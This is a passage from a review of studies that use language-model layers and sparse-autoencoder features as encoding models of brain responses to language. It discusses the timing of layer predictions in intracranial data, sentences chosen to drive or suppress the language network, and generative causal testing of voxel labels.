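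In the inferior frontal gyrus, layer 22 of 48 in GPT-2 XL predicted the responses best on average. Two fMRI studies found almost the same peak. Guo, Wu and Yiu's scores for stories were highest at layers 20 to 24, and Tuckute and colleagues chose layer 22 because it best predicted responses to isolated sentences. The slow blood response that fMRI measures is therefore unlikely to cause the peak, at least in this model.

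The layers also differed in when they predicted best. In three of the four areas, deeper layers reached their highest scores later:

| Area | Electrodes | Correlation between layer number and best lag |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near early auditory cortex | 28 | No clear order |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

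GPT-2 XL's first layer best predicted activity in the temporal pole about 100 milliseconds before a word began, and its last layer about 400 milliseconds after. Goldstein and colleagues found a similar order with Llama-2, and also for words that GPT-2 XL had failed to predict.

The order might arise simply because early layers mostly represent the previous word, late layers mostly represent the current one, and the layers in between mix the two. To test this, the researchers made 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers followed the timing of the brain responses significantly more closely than the artificial ones did.

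Adjacent layers have similar vectors, so the 48 layers are not independent observations, and the very small p-values for these correlations overstate the evidence. Deeper layers also peaked later in a statistical model that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients, which is more convincing. But all the data come from one story, and only six electrodes covered the temporal pole.

This study may explain an earlier fMRI result, in which Antonello and Huth found that the last layer of GPT-2 Small added nothing to what its best layer could predict. In the intracranial data, by contrast, early and late layers of GPT-2 XL both explained part of the response that layer 22 did not. Late layers may predict a brief, later part of the response that fMRI merges with the rest. The studies also differed in model, regression method and brain areas, so timing may not be the only reason the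 results differ.

Timing does not seem to explain why middle layers predict brain responses best. If they did best in fMRI only because they match the middle of a long response, late layers should predict best at late lags. But Goldstein and colleagues report that middle layers consistently predicted better than the others across lags.

The order of the layers also does not show what content the brain processes at each moment. The researchers built separate descriptions of each word's sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning, but these predicted the responses less well than GPT-2 XL did and did not follow the same order in time. The researchers acknowledge that other implementations might do better. They also caution that a layer's function can change with the input, so we can't assume that early layers stand for grammar and later ones for meaning.

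Results are especially hard to interpret when a model's vector for a word predicts brain activity recorded before the word begins. The listener may have anticipated the word, but the vector also contains information about the preceding words, which the listener has already heard. Goldstein and colleagues suggest varying how predictable words are to separate the two explanations.

*Back to the Feature*, by Kleinman and Goldstein (2026), reports that the SAE features that predicted responses differed between brain regions and between the periods before and after a word began. If the result holds up, intracranial recordings can detect changes in content that a two-second scan would average away.

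Lasso's selection among correlated features is unstable, so even two halves of the recordings from a single region would produce somewhat different lists of selected features. Differences between the lists for different regions or time windows are evidence of real differences only if they are larger than the differences between such halves.

Intracranial datasets are small and rare. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that further training on more plentiful fMRI data improved a model's predictions of intracranial (ECoG) responses, even with only one fMRI sample every four seconds. The two signals must therefore share useful information about language. Training on fMRI could make small intracranial datasets more useful, but researchers still need the intracranial recordings to determine the order of events within a second.

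### Sentences that drive or suppress the language network

Researchers use the word "causal" for very different experiments. When Guo, Wu and Yiu removed semantic features, they tested how the regression makes its predictions, not how the brain responds. They call the method coarse and say that swapping feature values between matched texts would be a stronger test, but that natural stories do not provide such matches. Swapping would still test only the regression, because testing the brain requires changing what people hear or read.

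Tuckute and colleagues fitted an encoding model to the average response of the language network as a whole to 1,000 sentences, which Lepori and colleagues later used for a replication. The model scored 0.38 on held-out sentences, against a noise ceiling of 0.56. They then used it to search about 1.8 million sentences and chose 250 with very high predicted responses and 250 with very low ones. The high-response group included "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the low-response group included "We were sitting on the couch".

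Three new people read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with the original sentences, the response was 85.7% higher for the sentences chosen to drive the network and 97.5% lower for those chosen to suppress it. In a second experiment, four other people read the sentences grouped into blocks by type. The differences were in the same direction but smaller (12.9% higher and 56.6% lower), so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

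The encoding model also predicted differences between individual sentences well for the new participants, whose data it had never used. Its predictions correlated with their average responses at 0.43 over all 1,500 sentences and at 0.30 over the original 1,000, which exclude the extreme sentences that could raise the correlation.

The experiment confirms that a middle layer contains information about what makes the language network respond strongly. It does not show which features matter, because the driving sentences differed from the suppressing ones in many ways at once. A later analysis identified surprisal and how well-formed a sentence is as key influences, which fits Lepori and colleagues' finding that surprisal alone predicts much of the response in frontal language areas. The experiment also does not test whether middle layers predict brain responses best, because the researchers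 did not use early or late layers to choose any sentences.

### Testing an explanation for one voxel

Generative causal testing is a more specific method that turns an encoding model into a short description of what a voxel responds to, then tests the description with new stories. Antonello, Singh and colleagues used encoding models of three people's responses to spoken stories to find the phrases of one to three words with the highest predicted responses for each voxel. GPT-4 summarised these phrases in candidate labels such as "food preparation", and the researchers kept the label whose generated examples had the highest predicted responses.

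GPT-4 then wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on the label for one of 17 voxels. The same three people read the stories in the scanner. Of the 51 voxels tested, 41 responded more strongly to the paragraph about their label than to the others. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. Because the encoding models came from spoken stories and the test used written ones, the speaker's voice cannot explain the increase.

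The success rate applies to carefully chosen voxels. The researchers began with 500 well-predicted voxels per person, kept the 40 for which encoding models based on two language models agreed most closely, and picked 17 of these by hand. Results also varied between labels. In the person who read the most stories, responses rose by 0.79 standard deviations for "measurements" and 0.60 for "food preparation", but fell slightly for "emotion" and "surprise".

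The method can also separate kinds of content that usually occur together. At first, three brain areas known to respond to places each responded to the paragraphs written for the other two. The researchers then looked for labels that would drive one area and suppress the others. A new set of paragraphs with location names, but without the directions that often accompany them in ordinary speech, selectively drove one of the three areas, the retrosplenial cortex. These paragraphs serve the same purpose as scans 5 and 6 in the example of family and emotion.

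The label that worked for the second area, the parahippocampal place area, was "unappetizing foods", which is odd for an area known for responding to scenes. It may capture a real difference from the other two areas without describing the area's main function. The third area's label drove responses in all three areas. A successful test therefore confirms that some content affects a response, but other labels might work as well or better.

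Antonello, Singh and colleagues used the same approach on five language regions in two people and found no text that drove one region while suppressing the others. The five regions also responded more similarly to the various labels than most random pairs of brain regions did. These results support Lepori and colleagues' finding that language areas share features. They are also evidence against strong specialisation within the language network, but not against the differences Guo, Wu and Yiu report between language areas and regions such as the angular gyrus. However, a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, especially since the method found a selective label for only two of the three place areas.

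Even a successful label may be too specific or too general. One voxel was labeled "birthdays", but the researchers think it more likely that such a voxel responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. They could test this by comparing its responses to paragraphs about weddings and reunions with its responses to paragraphs about birthdays. Similar comparisons could test whether voxels really respond more to general SAE features than to fine-grained ones.

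### A test based on SAE features

A feature-based experiment would test a specific prediction. For example, in Lepori and colleagues' encoding models, a feature for scenery lowers the predicted response of voxels tuned to abstract meaning. Researchers could search a large collection for sentences that activate this feature and match them with sentences that don't, keeping surprisal, length, speaking time and the other important features as similar as possible. They would then measure how much, if at all, the first group lowers the response in new participants.

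The most informative sentences would be those where the feature and its label disagree:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes scenery | Label and feature agree | Label without the feature |
| Sentence does not describe scenery | Feature without the label | Label and feature agree |

It is hard to distinguish a feature labeled "scenery" from a simple question about whether a sentence describes scenery in an ordinary encoding study, because the two agree on most sentences. Sentences where the label is wrong would separate them. If the brain response still followed the feature on those sentences, the feature would capture something the question misses, but if it followed the label, the question would be the better predictor.

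Such an experiment could test only a few features at a time. If a feature changed one voxel's response by 0.2 standard deviations, about the average effect in generative causal testing, researchers would need roughly 390 sentences with the feature and 390 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Tuckute and colleagues' participants each read 1,500 sentences over three sessions, enough to test one or two features this way. Averaging over similar voxels or varying several features at once would make the experiment more efficient, but testing thousands of features would still be infeasible.

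Neither of the two main SAE studies ran a test like this. Lepori and colleagues suggest, as a next step, designing sentences to drive particular groups of voxels. Work on vision gives some reason to think this could work, since *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports that images optimised with an encoding model reliably drove fMRI responses in the targeted regions.

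Antonello, Singh and colleagues tried a related method for text, without an SAE. While Llama-3 70B wrote a story, they shifted its internal activity in the direction that an encoding model associated with a stronger brain response. Shifting it too far made the text repetitive. For one person, these stories raised the encoding model's predicted responses less than stories written from labels did. The method failed for another person. Searching for existing sentences, as Tuckute and colleagues did, may therefore be a better way to test SAE features than steering a model with them.

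The same approach could test the middle-layer peak. Researchers would fit encoding models to an early, a middle and a late layer, then search for sentences on which their predictions disagree most. If new participants' responses followed the middle layer's predictions, its advantage would not depend only on the correlations in ordinary text. To test whether meaning is responsible, researchers could choose some sentences on which the layers disagree because of semantic features and others on which they disagree because of non-semantic features.
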